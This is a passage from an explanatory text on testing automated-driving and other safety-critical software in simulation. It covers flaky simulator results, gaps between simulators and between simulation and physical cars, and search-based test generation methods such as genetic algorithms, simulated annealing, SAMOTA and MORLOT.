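| Pylot, which contains several networks, CARLA | 5.6 | 1% | 6% |
| Transfuser, CARLA | 12 | 40% | 4% |
| Built-in driver, BeamNG | 2 | 67% | 74% |
| Built-in driver, BeamNG, empty single-lane road | 1 | 1% | not tested |

The last two rows use the same simulator and driving system, yet the share of flaky lane-keeping tests falls from 67% to 1% on a bare road without other vehicles. The two set-ups measure lane departures slightly differently, but the gap suggests that complex scenes cause much of the flakiness. Learned components do not necessarily increase it, since Pylot, which uses several networks, had no more flaky tests than CARLA's built-in controller.

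Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 tests that varied between runs and saw differences in the car's behaviour in all of them. Some differences were plausible, such as a car hitting another vehicle in one run and missing it in the next. Others were implausible, such as cars suddenly spinning around or, in one test, the streets disappearing.

Osikowicz and colleagues ran 128 scenarios ten times each in an older version of CARLA. They kept the driving network fixed so that any variation would come from the simulator. In 40 scenarios (31%), the number of violations differed between runs. The number of collisions with other vehicles varied most, while the number with pedestrians never changed. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, each of the 200 scenarios gave the same results on every run. But the MetaDrive scenarios contained no pedestrians or cyclists, and repeatable results can still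 be unrealistic.

Small differences in calculation can make the same test turn out very differently from one run to the next. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order may change between runs if several parts of the simulator run at once. This can put a car a few centimetres further forward at a junction, where the driving system then makes a different decision. Some simulators also use the computer's clock instead of simulated time, so their results depend on the computer's speed. For mobile robots, *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists two more causes, which are delays in messages between the robot's programs and variation in how long the neural network takes to run.

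The system under test may also behave differently from run to run. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* attributes many of its irreproducible failures mainly to Apollo, the system it tested. Unlike a simulator's errors, this variation may also occur on the road, so an engineer should not simply remove it from the tests.

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios, with at least ten runs of each. At five minutes a run, this minimum takes 25 hours. Ten runs will miss many rare failures. If a scenario fails in one run out of ten on average, the chance that ten runs all pass is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

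To save time, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a test's inputs and first result whether the test is flaky, meaning that its result varies between repeated runs. The test bench then repeats only the tests that the classifier flags. In three set-ups, the classifiers scored between 82% and 96% on a measure that accounts for both missed flaky tests and false alarms.

Some researchers discard flaky tests instead. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky and excludes them from its data. This is risky in safety testing because a small disturbance is most likely to change the verdict when the margin is close to zero, so the discarded tests may include the near misses that an engineer most needs to examine. It is safer to record how often a scenario fails and find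 out why, unless the runs show something impossible, such as a disappearing street.

### Replaying scenarios in a second simulator

A failure that occurs in every run may still result from one simulator's assumptions. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested this with PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians but does not brake. They connected it to two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and built nearly the same scene in both, with a pedestrian crossing a straight road and no buildings or shadows.

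In each simulator, an automated search ran 40 times for 150 minutes and produced 400 dangerous scenarios, in which the car hit the pedestrian or came very close. The researchers counted a scenario as unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then replayed each scenario in the other simulator.

| Replay | Unsafe scenarios before replay | Still unsafe | Newly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
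| From PreScan to Pro-SiVIC | 229 | 78 (34%) | 38 |
| From Pro-SiVIC to PreScan | 236 | 212 (90%) | 0 |

Replaying Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan suggests that the two simulators mostly agree, but replaying PreScan scenarios in Pro-SiVIC suggests the opposite. A useful comparison therefore needs to replay scenarios in both directions.

Of the 151 PreScan scenarios that were no longer unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, 45 were still dangerous, but PeVi now detected the pedestrian. In the other 106, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close. The simulated people's movements and clothes differed between the simulators, as did the sensor models. PeVi lost about a fifth of the messages from Pro-SiVIC, which may also have played a part. To compensate, Borg and colleagues repeated each run 20 times and used the most common result.

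The simulators also led to different explanations of the failures. In PreScan, most unsafe scenarios involved a fast car, while in Pro-SiVIC they mostly depended on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only consistent finding was that every generated scenario at 72 km/h or more was unsafe. A developer who relied on one simulator might therefore try to fix a weakness that PeVi does not have.

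*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses two simulators during the search and prioritizes tests on which their results agree. Such results are less likely to be caused by a fault in one simulator. But if both simulators produce unusually clear images, a network can detect a pedestrian in both whom it would miss on a real street. If the results differ, comparing them is not enough to determine which simulator is right.

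### Comparing simulated and physical tests

Only physical tests can answer that question. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran the same scenarios with a small physical car and a digital copy of it. They tested two driving systems on indoor tracks with obstacles. One uses a single neural network to convert camera images directly into driving commands. The other finds obstacles with lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, and plans its path with conventional software.

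Besides full simulation and fully physical tests, the study used two arrangements that combine them. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the physical car moves, but its driving system receives only simulated sensor data. In mixed-reality tests, the car uses its own sensors, and a computer inserts virtual obstacles into their data. The table gives the number of runs in which the car left the track or hit an obstacle.

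| Driving system and track | Physical test | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, obstacle on a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

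Simulation therefore produced both kinds of error. The camera network failed in simulation on a track that the physical car completed, and succeeded in simulation in a room where the physical car failed every time. On an easier track, with obstacles in plain view, every run succeeded in all four arrangements, so checking the simulator only there would have revealed no problem.

To find the cause of the lidar system's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight physical runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded. The failures had come from errors in detecting obstacles, which the simulator's ideal sensor data had hidden. This explains why using the real car with simulated sensors helped so little, and why mixed reality gave the same number of failures as the physical tests.

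The simulated car's movements were also inaccurate. Given the same commands, it travelled 30% farther than the physical car and turned left in a much tighter curve. Its braking distance was about 12% too short. If the running example's braking distance of 12.1 m came from a simulator with the same error, the real distance would be 13.8 m, and the car would stop 2.1 m short of the pedestrian instead of 3.8 m.

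The experiment used few runs and a slow model car, so its percentages do not apply to road vehicles. It did not test timing, because the driving systems ran on the same desktop computer in all four arrangements. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), an earlier comparison of a small car with its digital copy, also found important differences, but in some configurations simulation predicted the physical result well enough to make a physical test unnecessary.

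### Combining cheap and detailed simulation

A team with limited time can run many fast simulations or fewer detailed ones. The fast ones cover more scenarios, but they report some false failures and miss some real ones. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses between a fast and a detailed simulator for each scenario.

One method first runs a sample of scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator, then trains a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the two verdicts will agree. During the search for failures, a scenario goes to the simple simulator if the classifier gives agreement a probability above 0.8, and to the detailed one otherwise. Predicting agreement is easier than predicting how the car will behave, because the classifier only has to learn where the extra detail affects the verdict.

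In one of their test cases, which resembles the running example, a car drives along a straight road and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. The detailed simulator is CARLA, which provides simulated lidar data. The simpler one, which takes less compute, gives the driving system the true positions of obstacles and uses a simple model of the car's motion. A test fails if the car comes within 1 m of the pedestrian while still moving. The table shows averages over six three-hour searches and includes only failures confirmed in the detailed simulator.

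| Method | Tests run | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 663 | 17 |
| Detailed simulator only | 360 | 76 |
| Prediction of some test results, detailed simulator for the rest | 310 | 164 |
| *SimFusion* | 410 | 247 |

The less detailed simulator ran almost twice as many tests as the detailed one but yielded less than a quarter as many confirmed failures. In a second case, where another vehicle cuts in ahead of the car, it ran 613 tests on average and found no confirmed failures. An automated search concentrates on scenarios similar to the worst ones it has found so far. If those are dangerous only in the less detailed simulator, the search keeps testing scenarios that are unlikely to yield confirmed failures.

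Across all three test cases, *SimFusion* found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone. The classifier may account for only part of this gain. Sorokin and colleagues also tried choosing between the simulators at random, and *SimFusion*'s lead over that method was only 17% for one driving system and 22% for the other. If those runs are comparable with the main experiment, choosing at random already finds about twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone.

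A pass in the less detailed simulator remained weak evidence even with the classifier. When the researchers reran a sample of these passes in the detailed simulator, 20% failed in the pedestrian case and 16% in a motorway case with the other driving system. An engineer looking for defects may accept such misses in return for finding more failures, but the passes need further checks before they can be used to show that the car is safe. Even the confirmed failures are only as realistic as the detailed simulator, which in the pedestrian case was CARLA.

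The time saved also depends on how many searches use the classifier. Collecting its training data took 7.4 hours. Spread over six searches, this raised the average time per confirmed pedestrian failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for the detailed simulator alone. For a single three-hour search, the average would be about 152 seconds, so a team that expects to search only once would do slightly better with the detailed simulator alone.

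## Searching for the worst case in conventional systems

Once a test bench runs scenarios automatically, engineers have to decide which ones to run. Five parameters with 20 values each give 3.2 million combinations, and at ten seconds a run, one bench would need about a year to try them all. Search-based testing uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones, so that more runs come close to a failure.

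Researchers first developed the method for conventional systems. The running example can serve as a conventional system if the test bench gives the brake software the pedestrian's true position, because no neural network is then involved.

### The search loop

A search repeats a short cycle:

1. Encode each test as a list of numbers, with a lower and an upper limit for each number.
2. Run the tests.
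3. Score each result with a fitness function, which measures how close the run came to violating the requirement.
4. Alter the tests with the best scores to make new ones.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when a test violates the requirement or the time runs out.

For the braking car, the list might contain the car's speed, the distance at which the pedestrian appears, and the deceleration the road allows. A test of an elevator dispatcher, the software that assigns elevators to calls, could be a list of passengers with their arrival times and floors, scored by the longest wait. For a ship's collision-avoidance system, the numbers could be the positions, courses and speeds of nearby ships, and the score could be the smallest distance between any two of them. Engineers often design controllers in Simulink, a block-diagram tool, and many of these controllers respond to inputs that change over time,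 such as a throttle position. A test can give the input's values at a few moments, which the bench joins into a continuous signal.

The limits in step 1 need care. If they allow the pedestrian to appear 5 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the search will soon find a collision that no braking software could prevent.

### Scoring a violated safety condition

In 1999, Tracey and colleagues proposed cost rules for safety conditions, which Afzal and colleagues reproduce in their review. The engineer first negates the requirement, because the goal is to find a test that violates it. The rules then assign a cost of zero to a test that makes the negated requirement true and a positive cost to any other test. The engineer also chooses *K*, a positive constant in the rules.

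| Condition the search tries to make true | Cost |
|---|---|
| A statement that is either true or false | 0 if true, otherwise *K* |
| *a* = *b* | 0 if true, otherwise the difference between *a* and *b*, plus *K* |
| *a* ≠ *b* | 0 if true, otherwise *K* |
| *a* < *b*, or *a* ≤ *b* | 0 if true, otherwise (*a* − *b*) + *K* |
| *a* > *b*, or *a* ≥ *b* | 0 if true, otherwise (*b* − *a*) + *K* |
| *A* and *B* | cost of *A* + cost of *B* |
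| *A* or *B* | the smaller of the two costs |

Suppose again that the gap between the car and the pedestrian must stay above 1 m. The negated requirement is that the smallest gap is at most 1 m. With *K* = 10, the three runs from the earlier example have these costs:

| Smallest gap | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 m | (3.8 − 1) + 10 | 12.8 |
| 1.4 m | (1.4 − 1) + 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.6 m | condition is true | 0 |

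The search therefore ranks the second run above the first and stops at the third. As long as the car meets the requirement, the cost equals the margin plus *K*. Once the car violates it, the cost is zero whether the car stops 0.6 m away or hits the pedestrian. An engineer who wants the worst failure, rather than any failure, should use the margin, which keeps falling after the first violation.

The constant *K* matters when a failure requires several conditions at once. A stationary car 0.8 m from a pedestrian is not dangerous, so the engineer might search for a moment when the gap is at most 1 m and the speed is above 0.5 m/s. A test that meets the first condition and misses the second by 0.3 m/s has a cost of 10.3, while a test that misses both by 0.1 has a cost of 20.2. Without *K*, the second test would have the lower cost, although it meets neither condition.

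Signal temporal logic scores the same requirement by the larger of the two margins. A new test that reduces only the smaller margin does not change this score, but it lowers Tracey's sum. However, the sum adds metres to metres per second, so the engineer has to scale them sensibly.

### A genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a group of tests, called a population, and combines the better ones. The following version is simple enough to program directly, and its settings are reasonable starting values:

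1. Create 20 random tests within the limits, run them and calculate their costs.
2. Copy the two tests with the lowest costs into the next population unchanged.
3. Pick three tests at random from the current population and make the one with the lowest cost a parent. Repeat this to choose a second parent.
4. Create a new test by taking each number from one parent or the other with equal probability. This step is called crossover.
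5. Mutate the new test. If it has *n* numbers, change each one with probability 1/*n* by adding a random amount, typically about a tenth of the permitted range. Move any number that is now outside its limits back to the nearest limit.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the next population has 20 tests, then run the new ones and calculate their costs.
7. Return to step 2, and stop when a cost reaches zero or the search has used its budget of runs.

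Crossover can combine two harmless tests into a dangerous one. In this example, the delay before braking is 0.3 seconds.

| Test | Speed | Distance to pedestrian | Deceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 60 km/h | 25 m | 8 m/s² | Stops 2.6 m short |
| Second parent | 40 km/h | 20 m | 5 m/s² | Stops 4.3 m short |
| New test | 60 km/h | 25 m | 5 m/s² | Hits the pedestrian at 32 km/h |

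The new test has the speed and distance of the first parent and the wet road of the second. Crossover could equally have produced a slow car on a dry road, but that test would score poorly and would rarely become a parent.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing, named after the slow cooling of metal, works on one test at a time. It usually moves to better tests but sometimes accepts a worse one, which can lead it out of an area with no failures. A number called the temperature controls how often it accepts worse tests.

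1. Create a random test, run it and calculate its cost. Choose a starting temperature *t*.
2. Make a small random change to the test and run the changed version.
3. Subtract the old cost from the new one to get the difference *δ*. If *δ* is zero or negative, keep the changed test.
4. If *δ* is positive, keep the changed test with probability *e*^(−*δ*/*t*). To do this, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and keep the test if the number is below that probability. Otherwise return to the old test.
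5. Multiply *t* by 0.95.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the cost reaches zero or the search has used its budget of runs.

*Property-Oriented Testing based on Simulated Annealing*, by Abdellatif-Kaddour, Thévenod-Fosse and Waeselynck, starts the search at a temperature of 100 and allows 100 runs. With these settings, the probability of accepting a change that worsens the objective value by 10 is 90% at the start, 37% after about 45 runs, and almost zero by the end, when the temperature is about 0.6.

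The starting temperature has to suit the scale of the objective function. In the braking example, a small change may alter the gap by less than a metre, so a search at a temperature of 100 would accept almost every change and move at random. Abdellatif-Kaddour and colleagues adjusted their settings until the search accepted 40% to 60% of changes.

*Simulated Annealing Applied to Test Generation*, a follow-up by the same team (Waeselynck, Thevenod-Fosse and Abdellatif-Kaddour), explains why they chose simulated annealing. Each run of their system was slow, and they expected simulated annealing to need fewer runs than a genetic algorithm, which has to evaluate a whole population many times. They also saw no obvious way to combine two tests into a meaningful third, as a genetic algorithm would.

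### What researchers had tested by 2007

Afzal and colleagues looked for every study published between 1996 and 2007 that used such a search to test a non-functional property. Their database queries and manual searches produced 501 results, and they ended with 35 studies.

| Property | Studies | Main purpose of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Execution time | 15 | Finding the longest or shortest running time |
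| Security | 7 | Finding memory errors or attacks that escape detection |
| Usability | 7 | Building small sets of tests that cover combinations of settings |
| Safety | 4 | Finding violations of a safety condition |
| Quality of service | 2 | Choosing web services that meet agreed limits, or breaking those limits |

Genetic algorithms were the most common method, used in 21 studies. The studies categorized under usability fit that label only loosely, since they constructed combinations of inputs and did not measure ease of use.

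Several security studies compared fitness functions with one another but not with established ways of testing security. Del Grosso and colleagues studied buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and found that a score that included the distance to the end of the buffer worked better than scores based on which statements a test executed. Like the gap to a pedestrian, this distance helps a search because it distinguishes between tests that have not yet failed. Kayacik and colleagues used a search to disguise an attack from an intrusion detector, and lowered the share of the attack's actions that the detector classified as abnormal from about 65% to under 3%.

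Di Penta and colleagues searched for inputs that would make web services break agreed quality-of-service limits. Their genetic algorithm outperformed random search on an audio-processing service, and it made a real online chart-drawing service exceed its response-time limit.

Afzal and colleagues concluded that the field was still ad hoc and largely exploratory, except in work on execution time. Most studies each addressed one narrow problem, and researchers found it hard to turn many non-functional properties into a score. Five of the 35 studies, including two of the four on safety, had no comparison group.

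### Small programs and a car controller

In the earliest of the four safety studies, Tracey and colleagues applied their cost rules using genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. They tested only small functions, so Afzal and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

An example in Tracey's earlier work applies the rules to a routine that should count from 0 to 10 and then return to 0. The routine fails on a valid input if it receives a number below 10 and does not add one, or if it receives 10 and does not return 0. The search looks for each failure separately. An input of 14 is outside the valid range, so its cost includes (14 − 10) + *K*, which steers the search back towards valid inputs.

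Two other safety studies, by overlapping teams, used a genetic algorithm to test car controllers. Such a controller's response depends on what happened earlier, so each test needs a sequence of inputs rather than a single set of values. The researchers divided each input signal into sections and had the algorithm vary the length, height and shape of each section, which let them represent a long drive with a short list of numbers. The fitness function returned −1 for a severe violation of an output limit and otherwise measured how close the output came to the limit.

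The search found steadily better values and eventually a serious violation. The later of the two studies, *Evolutionary Safety Testing of Embedded Control Software by Automatically Generating Compact* (Pohlheim, Conrad and Griep, 2005), applied the method to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, and ran a separate search for each safety requirement. Neither study had a comparison group, so their results show that the method can find violations, but not that it finds them faster than random tests would.

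### The steam boiler

The remaining safety study did include a comparison with random tests, which performed better in the first round. Abdellatif-Kaddour and colleagues tested a program that controls the water level in a simulated steam boiler. If the level is too low or too high for more than five seconds, the boiler can explode. Ten devices can fail: four pumps, a sensor on each pump, a water-level sensor and a steam sensor. Each test was a list of faults and the control cycles in which they occurred.

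A score that records only whether the boiler exploded cannot guide the search. The team therefore added the intermediate goal of finding a dangerous situation, in which the program's data differ from the boiler's actual state, for example because the program has not detected a broken sensor. The team first searched for an explosion or a dangerous situation, then started from a dangerous situation and searched for further faults that would lead to an explosion.

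The team ran each method 35 times in the first step. For faults in the first five cycles, random sampling needed 3.8 tests on average to reach either goal, and basic simulated annealing needed 12.7. Results for other periods were similar. So many combinations of faults were dangerous that random sampling soon found one. Simulated annealing made small changes and could stay for a long time in an area without any dangerous combinations.

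The second step was harder, because only an explosion counted as a success. Each search could try up to 100 tests.

| Method | Searches that found an explosion | Total tests | Tests per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic simulated annealing | 6 of 35 | 3,146 | 524 |
| Random sampling | 17 of 35 | 2,668 | 157 |
| Revised simulated annealing | 20 of 35 | 2,296 | 115 |

The revised method no longer uses a temperature. When a change makes the score worse, the search accepts it with 30% probability, rejects it with 30% probability, and otherwise restarts from a new random test. The revised method clearly improved on the basic version, but its lead over random sampling was only three searches out of 35, which could easily be chance.

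The explosion found in the second step would have been hard to predict by hand. The steam sensor fails in the fourth cycle, but its frozen reading is so close to the correct value that the program does not detect the fault. This small error raises the highest water level that the program accepts as plausible. A pump then fails, followed by the water-level sensor, whose frozen reading is just below the raised limit. The program continues to use that reading until the boiler explodes. Without the steam-sensor fault, the reading would have been above the limit and the program would have shut the boiler down safely. The flaw was in the requirements, which the program had followed throughout.

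### Why the same search can succeed or fail

Waeselynck and colleagues later studied the boiler again to find out why simulated annealing had done so badly. They chose one of the harder second-step problems, which has 10,077,695 possible tests. (Each of nine devices can fail in one of five cycles or not fail at all, and at least one must fail, which gives 6⁹ − 1 tests.) Each search could now try 200 tests.

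| Method | Successful searches | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 26 of 35 | 4,187 |
| Simulated annealing, score from the first study | 16 of 35 | 4,453 |
| Simulated annealing, alternative score | 25 of 35 | 3,778 |
| Simulated annealing, alternative score with new constants | 33 of 35 | 2,573 |

The three versions of simulated annealing differed only in the score they used. To choose the new constants, the team measured the correlation between the scores of neighbouring tests, which differ by one small change. The correlation is near 1 if a small change usually has a small effect on the score and near 0 if the scores are unrelated. The new constants raised it from 0.52 to 0.62.

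An engineer can estimate this correlation before starting a search by making a series of small random changes and recording the results. Waeselynck and colleagues used ten series of 100 runs for each estimate. Because the changes do not depend on the score, the engineer can reuse the recordings to compare several sets of constants. With the new constants, an average search took 74 tests, compared with 120 for random sampling, so the tests saved exceed the 1,000 preparatory runs after about 22 searches.

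The team also tried simulated annealing on the artificial problem of finding one particular date among 401,865. Random sampling succeeded in 0.4% of searches with 2,000 tries each. Simulated annealing succeeded in at most 0.2% of searches when the score was random, and in 65.1% with the best combination of score and way of making small changes. Advice on which search algorithm to use is therefore of limited value without a description of how to score and alter the tests.

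### Searching for many failures in a controller

More recent searches often use the margin from signal temporal logic as their score. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2024) applied such a search to several standard test problems, including an automatic car transmission and a fighter jet's system for avoiding collisions with the ground. A transmission test is 30 seconds of throttle and brake signals, and the bench records the car's speed, engine speed and gear. A jet test sets only the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the bench records its altitude for 15 seconds.

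Many searches stop at the first violation, but a single failing test may not reveal the cause. If a car exceeds a speed limit in one test with full throttle and late braking, either could be the cause. Peltomäki and Porres therefore trained a neural network to generate many different failing tests. The network is part of the test generator, so the method also works on a conventional controller.

They compared the method with uniform random sampling, in which every permitted input is equally likely. The network's tests were typically as varied as the random ones, and their margins were much lower. The method also generally compared well with the leading tools from a 2023 competition at finding violations. However, these are simulated benchmark problems, and a low average margin does not mean every generated test fails.

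### How searches go wrong

The score may be flat, meaning it is the same for large groups of tests. A fitness function that records only "collision" or "no collision" has this defect, and a search that uses it is no better guided than random sampling. More elaborate scores can have the same problem. The boiler score in the first study was the smallest of four terms, and the term for an explosion was always 25 if the boiler survived. With the published constants, the two terms for wrongly detected faults fall below 25 only for a test with ten faults or none. For most tests, the score could therefore change only through the fourth term, which concerned the water level. Plotting the scores of a few hundred random tests before starting a search would expose such a defect.

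A search can also get stuck at a local optimum, a test that is better than all its neighbours but worse than some tests elsewhere. Suppose a car passes 1.2 m behind a pedestrian crossing the road. Small changes in walking pace may all increase the gap, even though a much slower pedestrian would still be in front of the car when it arrived. A simple remedy is to restart from a new random test, and the large share of restarts probably explains much of the revised boiler method's improvement.

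Most searches stop after a fixed number of runs, which engineers often choose simply to fit the time available. Waeselynck and colleagues tried to identify hopeless searches early by tracking the share of new tests that improved the score. In one version, they abandoned a search if this share stayed below 10% for at least a quarter of the permitted runs, which suggests that the search is stuck. They also abandoned it if the share stayed above 50% for that long, because the search was then improving too slowly to reach a failure in time. With the alternative boiler score, this rule stopped all ten unsuccessful searches, but also 12 of the 25 that would have succeeded. Those 12 would have needed many more runs, so successes per 1,000 tests still rose from 6.6 to 8.2.

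Measuring a program can change its behaviour. Tracey's rules can check conditions in the middle of a program, but only if the engineer adds instructions there to calculate the objective function. If those instructions delay the braking command by 10 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels another 14 cm, which is enough to turn a narrow pass into a failure. The engineer should rerun any failing test on the unmodified program and measure the result from outside. Rerunning failing tests will not reveal failures that the added instructions prevented, for example by changing the order in which two messages arrive.

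A successful search may only repeat a known failure. In the second step of the boiler study, the searches kept finding an explosion that the first step had already revealed and that was unrelated to the steam-sensor fault. Abdellatif-Kaddour and colleagues then ran each new test without that fault first, and discarded it if the boiler still exploded. The totals in the second-step table leave out the discarded tests and these extra runs, so the actual number of runs per success was more than twice what the table implies for all three methods.

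### When a search finds nothing

The boiler experiments also show that a failed search is weak evidence of safety. In the second step, every search examined a system with a fatal flaw. Basic simulated annealing missed it in 29 of 35 searches, or 83%. At that rate, ten independent searches would all miss it about 15% of the time. The best method in the follow-up missed the flaw in two of 35 searches, but the team had tuned it on a problem whose answer they already knew. An engineer searching for an unknown flaw cannot tell which of these miss rates is closer to the true one.

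A search also cannot find failures that its encoding excludes. In the first step of the boiler study, the team divided the tests into six groups, three of which allowed faults only from the fourth cycle onwards. No search in those three groups could have found two of the three kinds of explosion, because those two require a sensor to fail in the first two cycles. A search that varies only the car's speed and the road's grip cannot reveal that the brake software fails when two pedestrians cross at once.

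An engineer also cannot turn the number of passed tests from a search into a failure rate. If 1,000 tests come from a random sample of real road conditions, their results help estimate how often the car will fail on those roads. A search picks unusual conditions and chooses each test based on the results of earlier ones, so its results don't represent ordinary driving.

An engineer can make an unsuccessful search more informative by planting known defects. For the braking car, the engineer might lengthen the delay before braking from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in wet conditions only, repeat the search 20 times and count how often it finds a collision. The search adds nothing over random sampling if random sampling finds the defect as often with the same number of runs. If the search finds the defect in 19 of 20 attempts, then finding no collision in the original software is fair evidence against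 defects of that kind and size, within the conditions the encoding allows.

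## Finding failures in systems with learned components

A search on the braking software alone can be fast because the test bench supplies the pedestrian's true position. When the test includes the neural network, the simulator must produce detailed camera images throughout every run. *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) reports five to ten minutes per scenario for Pylot, a driving system that contains several networks. At that speed, a two-hour search allows about two dozen runs at most, so the genetic algorithm described earlier, with its population of 20, would barely get past its random starting tests.

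A complete driving system also has to meet many requirements at once, such as keeping to its lane, obeying traffic lights and avoiding pedestrians. If an engineer divided two hours of testing equally among six requirements, each would get two to four test runs. Some of those runs would go to requirements that the system never violates.

Learned components also make the scores a less reliable guide to failures, because a small change in lighting can determine whether a network detects a pedestrian. Failures may therefore occur in small, scattered regions, and a test close to one of them may look perfectly safe.

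### Searching for several violations at once

Many-objective search targets each requirement separately within a single search. Each test receives one score per requirement, such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian. The search keeps the tests that come closest to violating each requirement and combines them into new ones. When a test violates a requirement, the search archives the test and stops targeting that requirement, which leaves more time for the others.

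Adding the scores into one total would work less well, because a test in which the car almost hits a pedestrian but stays perfectly in its lane could rank below one with mediocre scores on every measure.

MOSA and FITEST are two established many-objective search algorithms. MOSA was designed to cover the branches of conventional programs, while FITEST shrinks its population of tests as the number of remaining requirements falls. Both have to simulate every test they consider, so slow simulations leave them little time to improve on their first tests.

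### Predicting which tests are worth running

SAMOTA, the method that Ul Haq, Shin and Briand propose, adds surrogate models to many-objective search. A surrogate is a simple statistical model that predicts a test's score from its parameters. Predictions are so much faster than simulations that the search can consider thousands of tests and simulate only the most promising. It works as follows:

1. Simulate a small, varied set of tests and record their scores.
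2. For each requirement that no test has violated yet, train a surrogate on all the results so far.
3. Run a genetic search on the predictions. For each of these requirements, simulate the test with the most dangerous prediction and the test with the least certain one.
4. For each remaining requirement, take the most dangerous fifth of the simulated tests and sort them into clusters of similar tests. Train a separate surrogate on each cluster, search with it, and simulate the best test it finds.
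5. Return to step 2 with the new results, and stop when the time runs out.

The surrogate in step 2 combines three types of model, and its uncertainty is the largest difference between their predictions. If they predict gaps of 2 m, 2.5 m and 6 m to a pedestrian, the uncertainty is 4 m. Simulating that test improves the next round of predictions even if the test is harmless.

The clusters in step 4 help when failures are scattered, because a single model fitted to all the dangerous tests obscures the differences between separate groups of failures. Clustering led to significantly more dangerous tests with all three types of model.

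Ul Haq and colleagues tested Pylot in CARLA against six requirements. They ran each search method 20 times for two hours and counted the requirements for which each run found a violation. A SAMOTA run picked at random has an 81% chance of doing better than a run of random search, counting ties as half. The figure is 56% for MOSA and 52% for FITEST, and neither differs significantly from the 50% expected of two equally good methods. MOSA and FITEST completed about five generations in two hours, while SAMOTA completed more than 800, most of them using predictions.

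SAMOTA needs some results before its predictions become useful, and it was slower than MOSA for the first 40 minutes. Giving it 587 simulated tests at the start removed this delay but made no significant difference by the end. Those tests would take 49 to 98 hours to simulate, so they are worth using only if an earlier project has already produced them.

A surrogate also needs inputs that are available before the test. In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a simulated car would leave its lane. They used 6,122 tests, half of them failures, selected from more than 32,000. The best predictions combined the shape of the road with the car's behaviour, such as its speed and steering. But the car's behaviour is known only once a test is running, so an engineer cannot use these predictions to skip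 a test that has never been run. Records from an earlier version of the car might help if the new version drives similarly.

### Changing the scene during a run

The searches described so far fix the whole scenario before the run begins. A real scene keeps changing, and whether a change is dangerous may depend on what the car has just done. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) presents MORLOT, which instead chooses each change during the simulation. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action works best in each situation.

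At each step, MORLOT records the position and movement of the car, the vehicle in front and a pedestrian, along with the weather, fog and light. It then makes one small change, such as raising the pedestrian's speed by 0.05 m/s or thickening the fog by 2.5 points on a scale of 100. The reward depends on how dangerous the situation becomes.

MORLOT keeps a table for each requirement that estimates the total future reward for each action in each state. The best action may differ between tables, so MORLOT uses the table for whichever unviolated requirement earned the highest reward in the previous step. To discover untried actions, it also chooses actions at random, always at the start of the search and 10% of the time after the first fifth.

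The experiment used Transfuser, which drives with a single large network, on three roads in CARLA. Each method ran ten searches per road, and each search lasted four hours, enough for about 48 simulations. The table combines the results from the three roads, showing how many of each method's 30 searches found a violation of each requirement.

| Violation | Random search | MOSA | FITEST | MORLOT |
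|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car leaves its lane | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 16 | 6 | 10 | 27 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late arrival | 17 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Traffic-light violation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Only MORLOT caused collisions with vehicles. In one example, the vehicle in front stopped abruptly and drifted out of the camera's view, and Transfuser hit it. MOSA and FITEST had to set every change in advance, in a list of up to 2,500 steps, so they could not react to the car. Ul Haq and colleagues left SAMOTA out of the comparison because they did not expect a surrogate to predict accurately from such a long list.

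Random search did better than MORLOT at making the car arrive late, possibly because the reward in the published formula rises as the car gets closer to its destination, which would steer a search away from late arrivals. MOSA and FITEST used the same formula and did even worse. However, the formula should also steer a search away from lane departures, and the guided searches did slightly better than random search at causing those. The program may therefore have calculated the reward differently from the published formula.

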